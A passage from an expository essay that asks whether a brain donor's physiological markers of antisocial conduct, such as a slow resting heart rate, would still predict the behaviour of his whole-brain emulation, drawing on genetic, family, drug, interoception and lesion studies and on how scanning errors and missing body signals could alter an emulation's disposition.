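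Suppose one variant lowers the heart rate by half a beat a minute, and people who have it score 0.005 points higher on a scale of antisocial behaviour. Dividing 0.005 by −0.5 gives −0.01, so each extra beat a minute lowers the score by an estimated 0.01 points. One variant gives a very imprecise estimate, so researchers repeat the calculation for many variants and average the results, giving more weight to the more precise estimates.

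The method requires three assumptions:

- The variants affect heart rate.
- They have no association with other influences on both heart rate and behaviour, such as social class.
- They affect behaviour only through heart rate.

Karwatowska and colleagues applied the method to two existing genetic datasets with no participants in common. One related gene variants to heart rate in 458,835 people in Britain, and the other related them to antisocial behaviour in 85,359 people. They started with 300 variants, then dropped eight that they could not match reliably between the datasets and 14 that were more strongly associated with behaviour than with heart rate, which left 278.

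The estimated effect was −0.0004 per beat, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −0.004 to 0.004. Five other ways of combining the variants, which allow for different violations of the assumptions, also gave no significant effect. To check the method, the researchers used heart-rate variants to test for an effect on heart rate variability, which heart rate should influence, and found one.

The paper lists several reasons for caution. The behaviour dataset was small by the standards of genetics, so the study could have missed a small effect. The dataset also mixed mild delinquency with violent crime, and heart rate might matter only for the most violent people. The heart-rate data came from older people than the behaviour data, so an effect confined to adolescence might not appear. Nobody can fully verify the method's assumptions.

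The first of these caveats has limits. If the behaviour scale is in standard deviations and people's heart rates typically differ by about 10 beats, the association in living people would correspond to an effect of about −0.01 per beat. The confidence interval excludes an effect that large but leaves room for a causal effect less than half as big, which would be very hard to use in practice.

The result is also some evidence against a common cause. If a gene variant acted on the brain in a way that both slowed the heart and made people bolder, it would violate the third assumption and should push the estimate away from zero. But many of the 278 variants presumably act on the heart itself, and these would provide no evidence about a cause in the brain.

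### Brothers and twins

Studies of relatives lead to a different conclusion about genes. *The causal nature of the association between resting pulse in late adolescence* (Kendler, Lönn and colleagues, 2020) used the conscription examinations of 369,301 Swedish men born between 1960 and 1980, who were followed for 29 years on average. It compared men who later committed crimes with cousins, half-brothers, brothers and identical twins who did not.

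Kendler and colleagues concluded that the association between a slow heart and crime came entirely from causes that relatives share, as did the associations with drug abuse and alcohol problems. If a slow heart itself led to crime, a brother with a criminal record should usually have a slower heart than one without, even if they are identical twins. That difference should shrink as relatives become closer, and disappear between identical twins, if families instead pass on something that causes both. The method could detect a direct effect, since a fast heart appeared to contribute directly to depression and anxiety.

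The shared causes are probably genetic, because genes entirely explained why the men's heart rates resembled their relatives'. Baker, Tuvblad and colleagues (2009) reached a similar conclusion about children in *Resting heart rate and the development of antisocial behavior*. They compared twins at two points between the ages of 9 and 14, using parents' ratings of aggression, delinquency and psychopathic traits. Genes that influenced both heart rate and behaviour explained the whole association between them. But the heritable part of heart rate accounted for only 1 to 4 per cent of the genetic variation in antisocial behaviour.

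Karwatowska and colleagues looked for the same genetic overlap in their own data and estimated a genetic correlation of 0.057, too small to distinguish from zero. This differs less from the family studies than it seems to, because 1 to 4 per cent of the variation corresponds to a genetic correlation of only 0.1 to 0.2 in size, and the method Karwatowska and colleagues used detects only common gene variants, which account for a fraction of what people inherit. Rare variants might supply the rest of the overlap. The family studies may also have overestimated a very small overlap.

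### Drugs that slow the heart

Beta-blockers, which doctors prescribe mostly for high blood pressure and heart disease, lower heart rate and blood pressure by blocking the action of adrenaline and noradrenaline. If a slow heart rate caused violence, taking beta-blockers should make people more violent.

Molero, Kaddoura and colleagues (2023), in *Associations between β-blockers and psychiatric and behavioural outcomes*, followed 1.4 million Swedes who took beta-blockers at some time between 2006 and 2013. They compared each person's periods on and off the drug, which removes the influence of anything constant for that person, such as genes or childhood. The hazard ratio for a charge of violent crime was 0.87 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.81 to 0.93), so the rate of charges was about 13 per cent lower on the drug.

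| Comparison within the same people | Hazard ratio for violent-crime charges | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| On beta-blockers against off | 0.87 | 0.81–0.93 |
| People with an earlier violent crime only | 0.82 | 0.74–0.91 |
| People in hospital with heart disease around the start of treatment | 0.85 | 0.73–0.98 |
| On ACE inhibitors, another blood-pressure drug | 1.01 | 0.91–1.14 |
| On antihistamines | 1.23 | 0.93–1.63 |

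Other drugs did not have the same association, so regular contact with doctors is an unlikely explanation. Frailty is also an unlikely explanation, because the reduction was about as large in people without serious heart disease as in people with it. Two small randomised trials in psychiatric patients also found that beta-blockers reduced violence.

This is evidence against the literal version of the sensation-seeking account, in which a slower heart makes people seek more excitement. But many beta-blockers also enter the brain, and Molero and colleagues mention mild sedation and a weaker fight-or-flight reaction as possible reasons for the reduction. A slower heart could make a person slightly more violent while the drug's calming effect on the brain outweighs the increase. The comparison also can't remove influences that change over time, such as a man giving up drinking in the same month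 he starts taking the tablets. Nearly 87 per cent of the participants were 50 or older, and only 0.7 per cent faced a violent charge during the study, so the result may not apply to the young men who commit most violence.

Ignoring the body may also be a mistake. Water-soluble beta-blockers enter the brain less easily than fat-soluble ones, yet both types were associated with fewer violent charges. If part of the benefit comes from a calmer body during a quarrel, the body's reactions to provocation would affect conduct even though its resting heart rate did not. However, Molero and colleagues warn against relying on such comparisons between drug types because they made so many of them.

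Together, the genetic, family and drug studies make it unlikely that a slow resting heart causes much antisocial conduct. A common cause in the brain is the best remaining explanation for whatever part of the association is real, although the failure to find shared genes in the larger genetic datasets counts against it. If this explanation is right, the donor's heart rate of 52 is still evidence about his brain after his heart is gone, though at best it is as weak as it was before the scan.

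### When a measurement keeps its meaning

The argument so far concerns the old reading in the donor's file. Someone might also measure the emulation itself, perhaps by giving it a simulated heart and taking its pulse. We would then need to know whether the same reading means the same thing in an emulation as in a living person.

The psychologist William Meredith gave the standard answer in *Measurement Invariance, Factor Analysis and Factorial Invariance* (1993). A measurement is invariant between two groups if people with the same amount of the underlying trait have the same distribution of scores, whichever group they belong to. In symbols, with X for the score and W for the trait:

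P(X | W, group) = P(X | W)

For a simple linear measurement, the score has three parts:

X = τ + λW + ε

Here τ is the average score of people with an average amount of the trait (W = 0), λ is how much the score changes per unit of the trait, and ε is noise. In Meredith's terms, invariance is weak if only λ is the same in both groups, strong if τ is the same as well, and strict if the amount of noise also matches.

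Suppose, using invented numbers, that living people have a heart rate of 70 − 4W, plus noise, where W is fearlessness in standard deviations. Engineers build a simulated heart that runs slightly slow, so emulations have a heart rate of 60 − 4W, plus noise. A clinician who used the human scale would read a pulse of 60, which is typical for an emulation of average fearlessness, as 2.5 standard deviations above average, among the most fearless 1 per cent of people. Comparisons between emulations would still be sound, because the slope λ is still −4. If the engineers instead fixed the simulated heart at 60 beats a minute for everyone, λ would be zero and the pulse would contain no information about fearlessness.

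To test for invariance, researchers need several measurements of the same trait in many members of both groups. With one measurement, they can't tell whether a low score reflects the trait or the instrument. There are no emulations to measure, so for now invariance between people and emulations is an assumption. Even if it held, it would only guarantee that the reading still measured fearlessness, and fearless emulations might not behave as fearless people do.

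### Conditions for transport

The computer scientists Judea Pearl and Elias Bareinboim addressed that second problem in *External Validity* (2014), which sets out when researchers can carry a finding from one population to another. In their method, the researcher draws a diagram of what causes what, marks every point where the two populations might differ, and checks whether the old findings, combined with what is known about the new population, are enough to work out the relation there.

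Age gives a simple case. Imagine that among people with slow hearts, 10 per cent of those under 25 commit an offence within a year, and 2 per cent of older people do. In a city where half of the slow-hearted people are under 25, the overall rate is 6 per cent. In a second city, only a tenth of them are. If the rates within each age group are the same in both cities, the overall rate in the second is 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 2, or 2.8 per cent. Nobody has to record a single crime there to work this out. The general formula, with x for the marker, y for the conduct, z for age and a star for the new population, is:

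P*(y | x) = Σ P(y | x, z) P*(z | x), summed over all values of z

The formula is valid only if, among people with the same heart rate and age, conduct does not depend on which city they live in. Stricter policing or cheaper drugs in the second city could break that condition. Researchers could add policing and drug prices to z if they had studied people under similar policing and prices elsewhere.

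That last step fails for an emulation. The donor's emulation has no body, unlike living people, and one could add "has a body" to the formula as another value of z. But the calculation would then require the rate of misconduct among people with slow heart rates and no bodies, and no study has included such people. The only alternative is to argue from knowledge of the causes that having no body doesn't change how the brain trait affects conduct. The causal evidence on heart rate is relevant to that argument but is far from establishing it.

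The evidence linking heart rate to violence in male youths came from three studies in Britain and Sweden until Murray and colleagues studied Brazil, a poorer and more violent society. They found the same association in boys but not in girls. Risk tools based on criminal records and social background have failed to carry over even between people born in different years. All these populations had human bodies and lifespans, so a predictor's success among them is only mildly encouraging about emulations, and a failure is more worrying.

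### Slope, spread and everything else

Even if the marker keeps its meaning and the causes stay in place, the correlation between marker and conduct can change. Suppose that conduct is b times the marker plus everything else that affects it. Let s be the spread of the marker, measured as its standard deviation, and let e² be the variance in conduct that comes from everything else. The marker contributes b²s² to the variance in conduct, so the total variance is b²s² + e², and the correlation is:

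r = bs / √(b²s² + e²)

The slope b depends on the causes that connect the marker to conduct. The spread s depends on who is in the population, and e² depends on how much their circumstances and other traits vary. We can see how each of them matters by starting with a correlation of 0.20, which is about twice as strong as the real association for heart rate.

| Change | b | s | e² | r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
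| None | 0.2 | 1 | 0.96 | 0.20 |
| Half the spread in the marker | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.96 | 0.10 |
| Half the unexplained variance | 0.2 | 1 | 0.48 | 0.28 |
| Twice the unexplained variance | 0.2 | 1 | 1.92 | 0.14 |
| No link between marker and conduct | 0 | 1 | 0.96 | 0 |

If a committee rejected the half of its candidates with the slowest heart rates, the spread of heart rates would shrink to about 0.6 of its original value, and the correlation among those accepted would fall from 0.20 to about 0.12. Somebody who later studied their emulations might conclude that emulation had weakened the marker, when the committee had removed the people whom the marker distinguished best. Somebody might also wrongly conclude that emulation had strengthened the marker. If every emulation did the same work in the same virtual office, e² would fall and the correlation would rise, although the marker had no more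 influence on conduct than before.

The average level of conduct does not appear in the formula. If emulations all committed three more offences a year than living people with the same heart rates, the correlation would still be 0.20, but predictions based on living people would all be three offences too low.

### Who would volunteer

Emulations would be made from people who wanted to be emulated, or at least agreed to it, and those people may differ from the conscripts and schoolchildren in the heart-rate studies. *The dark path to eternal life* (Laakasuo, Repo and colleagues, 2021) looked for such differences in an online survey of 1,007 English-speaking adults, because some AI safety researchers feared that callous or selfish people would be especially keen on uploading and would use it to gain power over others.

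Participants filled in personality questionnaires and then read a story about a scientist who injects himself with tiny robots. The robots replace his neurons one by one, copying each one's function to a computer. His body falls to the floor, and he wakes up inside the computer. The participants then judged whether what he did was right.

The researchers preregistered the prediction that people with more psychopathic traits would approve more. Their planned analysis found a weak link, but it disappeared after a small change to the statistical model. When they replaced psychopathy with Machiavellianism, a tendency toward calculated manipulation of others for personal benefit, they found a stronger and more stable association with approval. This analysis was exploratory, so it needs confirmation in a new sample.

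The contrast between the two traits depends heavily on statistical adjustment. Without it, approval correlated about equally with Machiavellianism (0.18) and psychopathy (0.15). The traits also correlated with each other (0.53), so people high in one tend to be higher in the other. Adjustment helps show which trait explains the approval, but the unadjusted figures are more relevant to a committee choosing donors, because it has to take each person's traits together.

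The survey's correlations imply a fairly small difference between volunteers and the general population. If only the most approving tenth of people volunteered, they would average about 0.32 standard deviations above the general population in Machiavellianism and about 0.26 in psychopathy. The spread of either trait would shrink by only about 1 per cent. The survey therefore gives little reason to expect self-selection to weaken a marker's correlation with conduct by narrowing the range of donors. It gives more reason to expect a higher average level of misconduct, which would make the marker's predictions of misconduct too low.

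Approving of a fictional scientist is different from having one's own brain destroyed, and the people who would go through with it may be much more unusual than the survey suggests. If they were mainly Machiavellian, the slope for heart rate could also change. In the British cohort, a slow heart rate was associated with a taste for excitement, which tends to lead people into fights and reckless behavior. A calculating person who harms others only when he benefits need not have that taste, and his heart rate might be ordinary.

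## What is lost or altered when a brain is scanned and runs without its body

A cautious clinician would want to repeat the donor's two measurements on the emulation before relying on them, but might be unable to repeat either. The emulation has no pulse. The scanner measured the donor's weak response to errors through changes in blood oxygen, and a model made only of neurons has no blood. Engineers could add the missing parts, but the emulation might still behave differently from the donor, either because his brain relied on signals from his body or because the scan was inaccurate.

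### Which markers still exist

To scan a brain at the level of synapses, technicians preserve it chemically, remove it, cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick and image each slice, usually with an electron microscope. The scan does not record the heart, glands or skin, so if engineers emulate only the brain, some markers disappear and others change.

| Marker | What remains in an emulated brain | What a new reading would require |
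|---|---|---|
| Resting heart rate, heart rate variability | The brain's signals to the heart | A simulated heart that responds to those signals |
| Skin conductance | The brain's part in commanding sweat | Simulated sweat glands and the nerves that drive them |
| Hormones such as cortisol and testosterone | The brain's signals to the glands | Simulated glands and blood, and receptors in the brain model |
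| fMRI response to errors | The neural activity behind it | A model that computes blood flow and oxygen from neural activity |
| Electrical response to errors | The activity of the neurons behind it | A calculation of the voltage that electrodes on the scalp would record |
| Brain volume, cortical thickness and surface area | Dimensions fixed at the scan and distorted by tissue preparation | Nothing would be gained, as the emulation does not grow or shrink |
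| Gene variants | Their effects on wiring, and model parameters that represent their continuing effects | The donor's genome, read from a blood sample |

An engineer could try to read the brain's commands to the heart and sweat glands instead of the organs' responses. *Neural Activity Relating to Generation and Representation of Galvanic Skin Conductance Responses* (Critchley, Elliott and colleagues, 2000) used brain scans to look for the activity that produces a sweat response and the activity that represents it afterwards. An accurate emulation should contain the activity that produces the response, even though it has no skin. But the studies of antisocial conduct measured sweat, so nobody knows what strength of command corresponds to a low reading. A scan of the brain alone would also miss the last nerve cells in the pathway, which are in and near the spinal cord.

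The fMRI signal has a similar problem. To get a comparable reading from the emulation, engineers would have to calculate how much blood flow would have risen after an error. They might well have left blood flow out, because *Functional Tests Guide Complex “Fidelity” Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation* (Linssen and Koene, 2025) lists it among the processes that have little detectable effect on behaviour and that a modeller may think irrelevant. If they added it with standard blood vessels and the emulation's error response came out normal, the clinician would not know whether the donor's weak signal had come from unusual blood vessels rather than his neurons, or whether the emulation had failed to copy a weakness he really had.

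Brain size can still be measured, but the slices are a poor source because preparing tissue for imaging can change its size. Preservation and drying can shrink it, while expansion microscopy, another imaging method, swells it by design. If every length shrank by a tenth, surface area would fall by 19 per cent and volume by 27 per cent. Engineers could correct for uniform shrinkage, but different regions may shrink by different amounts. An ordinary MRI scan of the living donor would be a better source, and the only one comparable with the prison study that linked cortical surface area to psychopathy scores.

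Gene variants affect conduct partly by shaping the brain as it develops. Those effects are already in the donor's wiring, so they should survive an accurate scan. Other effects continue throughout life. Linssen and Koene give the example of COMT, a gene for an enzyme that breaks down dopamine in the front of the brain. A common variant of this gene goes with better working memory. An emulation has no enzymes, but its model may include a number for how quickly dopamine disappears. If engineers set that number from the donor's own tissue or genome, the variant's effect survives. If they use a textbook value, the effect is lost, although the donor's genome on file still lists the variant.

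### Old readings and new ones

The donor's heart rate of 52 beats a minute describes a living man on a particular day. It can serve as weak evidence about the emulation if the scan preserved the brain feature behind it. A new reading would reflect both the emulation and whatever equipment engineers had attached to it. Unlike the old reading, it could reveal a change since the scan, but it could also differ because somebody adjusted a setting.

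Suppose a company gives every emulation the same simulated heart, which always beats 70 times a minute at rest. The calmest emulation and the most violent one then have the same reading, so the marker's AUC is 0.5, as it was when the prediction was 20 per cent for everyone. A larger sample or a better algorithm would not help, because the readings do not vary.

A standard simulated heart that responds to the brain would preserve some of the variation in heart rate. In an invented example, heart rates in living people have a standard deviation of 10 beats per minute, so the variance is 100. Of this, 60 comes from the heart itself and physical fitness, and an independent 40 comes from the brain's signals. If everybody has the same simulated heart, only the 40 remains, and the standard deviation falls to about 6.3. Suppose the correlation between heart rate and conduct is −0.10 in living people.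 If the association comes entirely through the brain's signals, the correlation would strengthen to −0.10 × 10/6.3, or about −0.16, because the irrelevant variation is gone. If it comes through the heart and fitness instead, it would disappear. A heart with a fixed rate always makes the marker useless, but a responsive one could in principle make it slightly better than it is in living people.

### Whether body signals affect conduct

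The heart may affect behaviour whether or not anyone measures its rate. Fear makes the heart beat faster, and psychologists have argued for more than a century about whether a faster heartbeat also produces fear. The question was hard to test because drugs and electrical stimulation that speed up the heart usually also affect other parts of the body.

Hsueh, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Cardiogenic control of affective behavioural state*, avoided this problem in mice. They used a virus to put a light-sensitive protein into the heart muscle, then fitted each mouse with a vest containing a small light. Flashes through the skin made the heart contract at 900 beats a minute in half-second bursts, with pauses of a second and a half. This did not seem to bother the mice, which moved around normally and spent as much time on the side of a box where the light paced their hearts as on the other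 side.

Mice with paced hearts behaved differently from control mice when there was some danger. On a raised maze, they spent less time on the exposed arms. In another test, thirsty mice pressed a lever for water. Pacing made no difference while the lever was safe, but when one press in ten brought a mild shock, the paced mice pressed more slowly and three of the eight never finished the session. Mice without pacing held back only when the risk rose to three in ten. Pacing at 660 beats a minute, which is within the normal range for a mouse, did not affect behaviour on the maze or in an open arena.

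Hsueh and colleagues also traced the heartbeat's effect to the posterior insula, a brain region that processes signals from inside the body. Pacing increased activity there, and when they switched off neurons in the region, all six paced mice finished the lever task despite the shocks, compared with one of six in a control group. Switching off part of the prefrontal cortex did not have this effect. An emulation might therefore reproduce the heartbeat's effect without a heart, if engineers supplied the right signals to the pathway to the insula.

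These mice became more cautious, which suggests how removing the body could affect conduct, although the experiment did not measure aggression. If a pounding heart helps to stop a person from doing something risky, an emulation that never feels one might go ahead. The experiment provides no evidence that a slow resting heart rate, like the donor's, makes an animal bolder, because the method could not slow a mouse's heart below its normal rate. The human evidence already makes a large effect of resting heart rate unlikely, but a sudden rise at a dangerous moment may have effects that a low resting rate does not.

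### People whose brains receive fewer signals from the body

The neurologist Antonio Damasio proposed that bodily signals guide human decisions. According to his somatic marker hypothesis, a person considering a risky option has a bodily reaction, such as a tightening stomach, and the brain uses feedback from that reaction to steer the choice. Researchers usually test this with the Iowa Gambling Task, in which a player makes 100 choices from four decks of cards. Two decks lead to large losses, and healthy players gradually learn to avoid them. People with damage to the middle of the frontal lobe keep choosing those decks.

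North and O'Carroll (2001), in *Decision making in patients with spinal cord damage*, tested whether people need feedback from the body to choose well by studying patients who had lost much of it through complete spinal injuries at the neck. The patients chose as well as healthy people and won about as much money. North and O'Carroll point out that the vagus nerve, which does not run through the spinal cord, still carried signals from the patients' organs to their brains, and that hormones still reached their brains through the blood. They also mention a 1998 conference abstract in which people with damage to the nerves outside the brain and spinal cord did choose badly.

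Pure autonomic failure is a closer comparison for an emulation's loss of a responsive heart. In this disease, which begins in middle age, people lose the nerves that adjust heart rate, blood pressure and sweating. *Social and motivational functioning is not critically dependent on feedback* (2004) found that patients did as well as healthy people on the gambling task and on tests of recognising facial expressions, working out what others think and other kinds of social understanding. They did worse only on a test of attributing emotions, and that result needs confirmation, according to the paper. The paper suggests that the late onset may protect patients, because by middle age they have learned how to behave and their brains may represent the bodily reaction they would have had.

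The donor is also middle-aged, so his emulation would start with 40 years of experience in a body, which is mildly encouraging. But the patients' hearts still beat, their muscles still moved and their glands still released hormones, while an emulation without a body would lose all of this at once. A gambling task also can't show whether a person would cheat a colleague if he felt no dread of being caught.

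Losing the body may change feelings more than decisions. *Contribution of Interoceptive Information to Emotional Processing* (Lucci, Sablone and Nista, 2016) discusses a study in which people with complete spinal injuries recognised emotional faces normally but had difficulty judging their own emotional response to frightening and angry scenes. An emulation might similarly recognise another person's fear but report little feeling of its own, which a clinician could mistake for callousness.

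*Emotional and autonomic consequences of spinal cord injury* (Nicotra, Critchley and colleagues, 2006) shows another way a clinician might be misled. The researchers showed angry faces to seven people with spinal injuries and seven without, and followed one of the faces with a painful shock to the arm half the time. Both groups could say which face went with the shock. In the uninjured group, heart rate and blood flow in the fingers also changed at the sight of that face, but the injured group showed no consistent bodily sign of learning. They would have scored as poor learners on a test of fear conditioning that relied on such signs, as the Mauritius study relied on sweating. An emulation with no working body would also fail such a test, however well it had learned.

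The donor's second marker might change too. When the dangerous face appeared, the injured group had more activity than the others in the upper part of the anterior cingulate, the region that responded weakly to the donor's errors. They had less activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, an area low in the middle of the frontal lobe. If losing bodily feedback alters activity in the anterior cingulate, the emulation's reading could differ from the donor's even if the scan copied the region perfectly. The study is weak evidence for this. With seven people in each group, a study has an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference only if d is about 1.6 or more. Also, only three of the injuries were complete, and Nicotra and colleagues attribute some of the extra activity to a pain system that the injury had made more sensitive.

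Researchers still disagree about how to interpret this literature. *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related*, a recent review, calls the evidence against an important role for the body in emotion "rather overwhelming" and treats the somatic marker hypothesis as a weakened version of a nineteenth-century theory. *Interactions between visceral afferent signaling and stimulus processing* (Critchley and Garfinkel, 2015) describes experiments in which signals from the organs influence thought, feeling and behaviour. Both sides can be largely right, because the patients are good evidence that an adult can make sensible choices without normal bodily feedback, and the mice are good evidence that such feedback can alter a choice when it is present. A complete collapse of judgement is therefore unlikely in the donor's emulation, but a change in how it responds to threats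 is quite possible.

### No body, a generic body or the donor's own

Most plans for emulation do not require a complete body. In *Does whole brain emulation entail the emulation of mental disorders?*, Krzanowski and Krzanowski (2023) list this view among the standard assumptions that come from Sandberg and Bostrom. They also note the objection that the mind may be a product of the whole body. Zanichelli and colleagues say that brain models do not yet routinely include a body and an environment to interact with.

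| Option | Signals that reach the emulated brain | What a new heart-rate reading would show | Main concern about conduct |
|---|---|---|---|
| No body | None, or an artificial steady input | Nothing | Weaker or distorted reactions to danger |
| Generic body | Those of a standard heart, glands and muscles | Nothing if the heart rate is fixed; the brain's influence if it responds | A poor match with what the donor's brain was used to |
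| Body fitted to the donor | Close to those he had before the scan | Partly the brain's influence and partly the fitting | Errors in the measurements used for fitting |

Leaving out the body would deprive the brain of signals that affect how it works. Sensors in the large arteries send more signals to the brainstem as blood pressure rises. If an emulated brainstem received none, it would probably react as if blood pressure had collapsed, sending commands to speed up the heart and tighten the blood vessels. This reaction also affects the rest of the brain. Engineers would therefore have to invent an input that the brainstem treats as normal. If that input were steady, the emulation would be permanently calm in this respect, even during a quarrel. Nobody knows whether that would make it gentler or more reckless. The beta-blocker studies suggest that a calmer body might reduce violence, and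 the mouse experiment suggests that it might also reduce caution.

A generic body would avoid the silence but might not suit the donor. A standard heart at 70 beats a minute would beat about 35 per cent faster than his own, which is proportionally similar to the increase from 660 to 900 beats a minute in the mouse experiment. The comparison is very loose, because the mice had sudden bursts and the emulation would have a steady rate that it might get used to, but the difference could still have an effect. Hormones could cause more trouble, since they act on the brain for hours or days. An emulation with average testosterone or cortisol might differ from a donor whose levels were far from average.

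To fit a body to the donor, clinicians would have to measure more than his resting pulse before the scan. They would need to know how much his heart speeds up when somebody threatens him, how quickly it slows again and how his hormones vary over a day. The mouse evidence suggests that these reactions matter more for conduct than the resting rate does.

Fitting can also produce a reassuring reading that gives no evidence about the emulated brain. Suppose engineers adjust the simulated heart until it beats 52 times a minute at rest, as the donor's did. A clinician then measures a pulse of 52 and concludes that the emulation matches the donor. But the engineers would have reached 52 even if the emulated brain were sending the wrong signals, because they would have adjusted the heart to compensate. A fair check would use something they had not fitted, such as the change in heart rate after a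 verbal insult.

### Errors that change the disposition

Krzanowski and Krzanowski argue that an emulation could acquire a mental disorder in two ways. It would inherit the human brain's general tendency to develop disorders, and flaws in its construction might cause others. Such flaws are especially worrying when the donor has no criminal record, because his past would be a poor guide to the behavior of an emulation that differed from him in the relevant part of the brain.

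Brain injuries can change behaviour in very specific ways. *Gender and Hemispheric Asymmetries in Acquired Sociopathy* describes EVR, a financial controller who had surgery to remove a tumour from beneath the front of his brain. Afterwards, he performed normally on cognitive tests but lost his social tact and his sense of how to behave. He went bankrupt, and his wife and friends left him. The neurologists who reported the case called his condition "acquired sociopathy". Unlike people with psychopathy from childhood, EVR had learned how to behave and had behaved that way for most of his life, but he no longer applied what he had learned in real situations. An emulation with an equivalent fault in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex might have all the donor's knowledge, including of right and wrong, and still treat people badly.

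Damage elsewhere can have similar effects. Miller, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Lesion network mapping of focal injury-related aggression*, collected 61 published cases in which a person became aggressive, or in some cases committed a violent crime, after an injury to a limited part of the brain. The frontal lobe (23 cases) and the temporal lobe (22) were the most common sites, and no single region was injured in most of the patients. As in the psychopathy meta-analysis, the researchers used brain scans of healthy people to map the areas connected to each site. The cases fell into two groups. In 14 cases, the sites were connected to the anterior cingulate. In the other 47, which included 25 people with reported criminal behaviour, they were connected to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex.

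Both patterns also differed from those of 716 injuries that had caused other symptoms, which is a stronger test than overlap alone. However, doctors tend to publish striking cases, and the collection can't show how many people have similar injuries and remain gentle. Miller and colleagues acknowledge that many people with frontal injuries do not become aggressive. A comparable error in an emulation would therefore make antisocial conduct possible but not inevitable, and engineers could not rule out such conduct by checking only one region.

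The connections between regions also need checking. *Forensic neuropathology (2026)* describes a study by Kletenik and colleagues of 17 people with brain injuries associated with criminal behaviour. The study found damage to several bundles of long nerve fibres, including the right uncinate fasciculus, which links the lower frontal lobe with the front of the temporal lobe. A scan could reproduce both lobes accurately and still lose some of the fibres between them.

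Software has to follow each fibre from one slice to the next. A fibre that ran for 5 centimetres at right angles to slices 30 nanometres thick would cross about 1.7 million of them. If the software had a hypothetical one in ten million chance of losing the fibre at each slice, it would lose about 15 per cent of such fibres. For fibres half a millimetre long, the loss would be less than 0.2 per cent. Proofreaders would repair some of the breaks, but these errors affect long connections far more than short ones. Each region of the emulation might therefore work normally when engineers tested it alone. Linssen and Koene mention that proofreaders have found missing connections even in the reconstruction of a fruit-fly larva's brain, and that such errors in the reconstruction of a person's brain could erase or distort memories.

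None of this would alter the donor's file, even if the emulation had become much more dangerous than he was. A new measurement of resting heart rate might also look normal, because heart rate depends heavily on the brainstem, which the error may not have affected. A measure of bodily reactions might detect the error better, since people with damage to the lower frontal lobe often have weak bodily responses as well as antisocial behaviour. To look for an error, the clinician would compare the emulation with the donor rather than with a population of offenders. A large difference between two readings taken under the same conditions could reveal an error even if neither reading predicted crime.

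### Missing chemistry and matching activity

A perfect wiring diagram would still leave much unknown. Electron microscopy reveals little about which chemical signals a synapse uses, which receptors receive them or how ion channels are distributed in a neuron's membrane. Zanichelli and colleagues report that these properties often can't be determined from recordings of neural activity either, because many settings of a model can fit the same recordings.

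In *Similar network activity from disparate circuit parameters* (2004), Prinz, Bucher and Marder demonstrated this in a much smaller system, the circuit that controls a rhythmic movement in the stomachs of lobsters and crabs. They simulated more than 20 million versions of a three-cell model of the circuit, with different synapse strengths and neuron properties, and found that very different versions could produce virtually indistinguishable rhythms.

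An example with invented numbers shows why this matters for conduct. Two models of a neuron both fire quickly when excitation exceeds inhibition by more than 10 units. The first has an excitation of 10 and an inhibition of 4, and the second has 20 and 14. The difference is 6 in both, so an engineer who recorded their activity in calm conditions could not tell them apart. If stress then releases a chemical that halves inhibition, the difference rises to 8 in the first model and 13 in the second, and only the second begins to fire quickly. If neurons like these helped to restrain or trigger an angry reaction, two emulations could have the same error response in a quiet laboratory and behave very differently in an argument.

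Chemicals that change how neurons respond in this way are called neuromodulators. They include dopamine, serotonin, noradrenaline and many small proteins. Zanichelli and colleagues say that models still largely omit neuromodulation, and that sensors exist for only a small fraction of the hundreds of such signals in the brain, but they require even a minimal emulation to include interacting neuromodulatory systems. The omission could matter greatly for antisocial conduct. If the drop in violent charges among people taking beta-blockers arises partly in the brain, a model without noradrenaline could not reproduce that part. It might also lack whatever noradrenaline normally contributes to the donor's temper.

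### Functional tests of a changed disposition

Engineers can't include every biological detail in an emulation, so Linssen and Koene, who both work for the Carboncopies Foundation, propose measuring its fidelity with a broad set of standard tests. Engineers would then add detail where the tests reveal a mismatch, as far as their resources allow.

Some of the tests measure neural activity, such as how often neurons fire, how irregular the gaps between their signals are and how closely groups of neurons synchronise. These can catch technical faults, such as neurons firing together artificially because the computer advances time in steps that are too large. Other tests measure the person's memory, language, planning, motor skill, professional expertise and recall of private events. The emulation's results should match the donor's even where the donor does poorly, so the emulation of a dyslexic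 donor should be dyslexic.

Linssen and Koene mention tests of social understanding and helpful behaviour only briefly, and they describe their whole set of tests as necessary but not sufficient. EVR did well on cognitive tests after his surgery, which suggests that a set made up mostly of such tests would be a poor safeguard. An overall score could also hide a large change. If an emulation matched its donor exactly on 19 tests and differed by 3 standard deviations on a test of remorse, the average difference would be only 0.15 standard deviations. The tests most relevant to harming others need their own pass marks, which the engineers should set before they see the results.

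Because the donor can't be tested after the scan, he would have to take the same tests beforehand, preferably more than once. Suppose he scores 50 on a test of fair dealing, his score typically varies by 5 points from day to day, and his emulation scores 40. A gap of at least 10 points would arise by chance about one time in six with one session each, but only about once in 600 with five sessions each.

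EVR's trouble appeared in real situations, so questionnaires and laboratory puzzles would not be enough. The tests should include chances to gain by cheating, provocation by a rude person, and a partner who is weak and easy to exploit. The donor and the emulation would both need to believe that the stakes were real. Some sessions should take place under stress or fatigue, when differences in chemistry are more likely to show. People who knew the donor well could spend time with the emulation and judge whether its temper and its treatment of them had changed. Engineers could later run copies in staged situations, but even ordinary sessions with the donor's family might reveal changes that a memory test would miss.

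An emulation could test differently from its donor even if the scan was accurate. Linssen and Koene expect a person's needs, goals and personality to shift simply because he has left his body, and they suggest testing the emulation immediately, before it has had time to adjust. That would help to separate copying errors from later changes. But an immediate test can't reveal a fault in how the emulation learns, such as a failure to become more careful after a punishment, so engineers would have to repeat the tests over months or years. Even a perfect match would be reassuring only if the donor was not antisocial himself.

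## Running faster and in many copies

Even an accurately scanned emulation that passes every comparison with its donor could live in ways that he never could. Its operator could run it a thousand times faster than a living brain, or start thousands of copies from one saved state. In *The Age of Em*, Hanson (2016) applies standard economics to a world with cheap emulations and expects both practices to become normal. In his scenario, the typical emulation runs at about 1,000 times human speed, and most emulations are temporary copies that end after a short task. Speed and copying would both limit what anyone could learn from the readings in the donor's file, even though the readings would stay the same.

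### Speed on its own

If the state s covers a simulated body and the virtual surroundings as well as the brain, the emulation's rule for changing state needs no outside inputs. With n counting the steps, it becomes:

s(n+1) = F(s(n))

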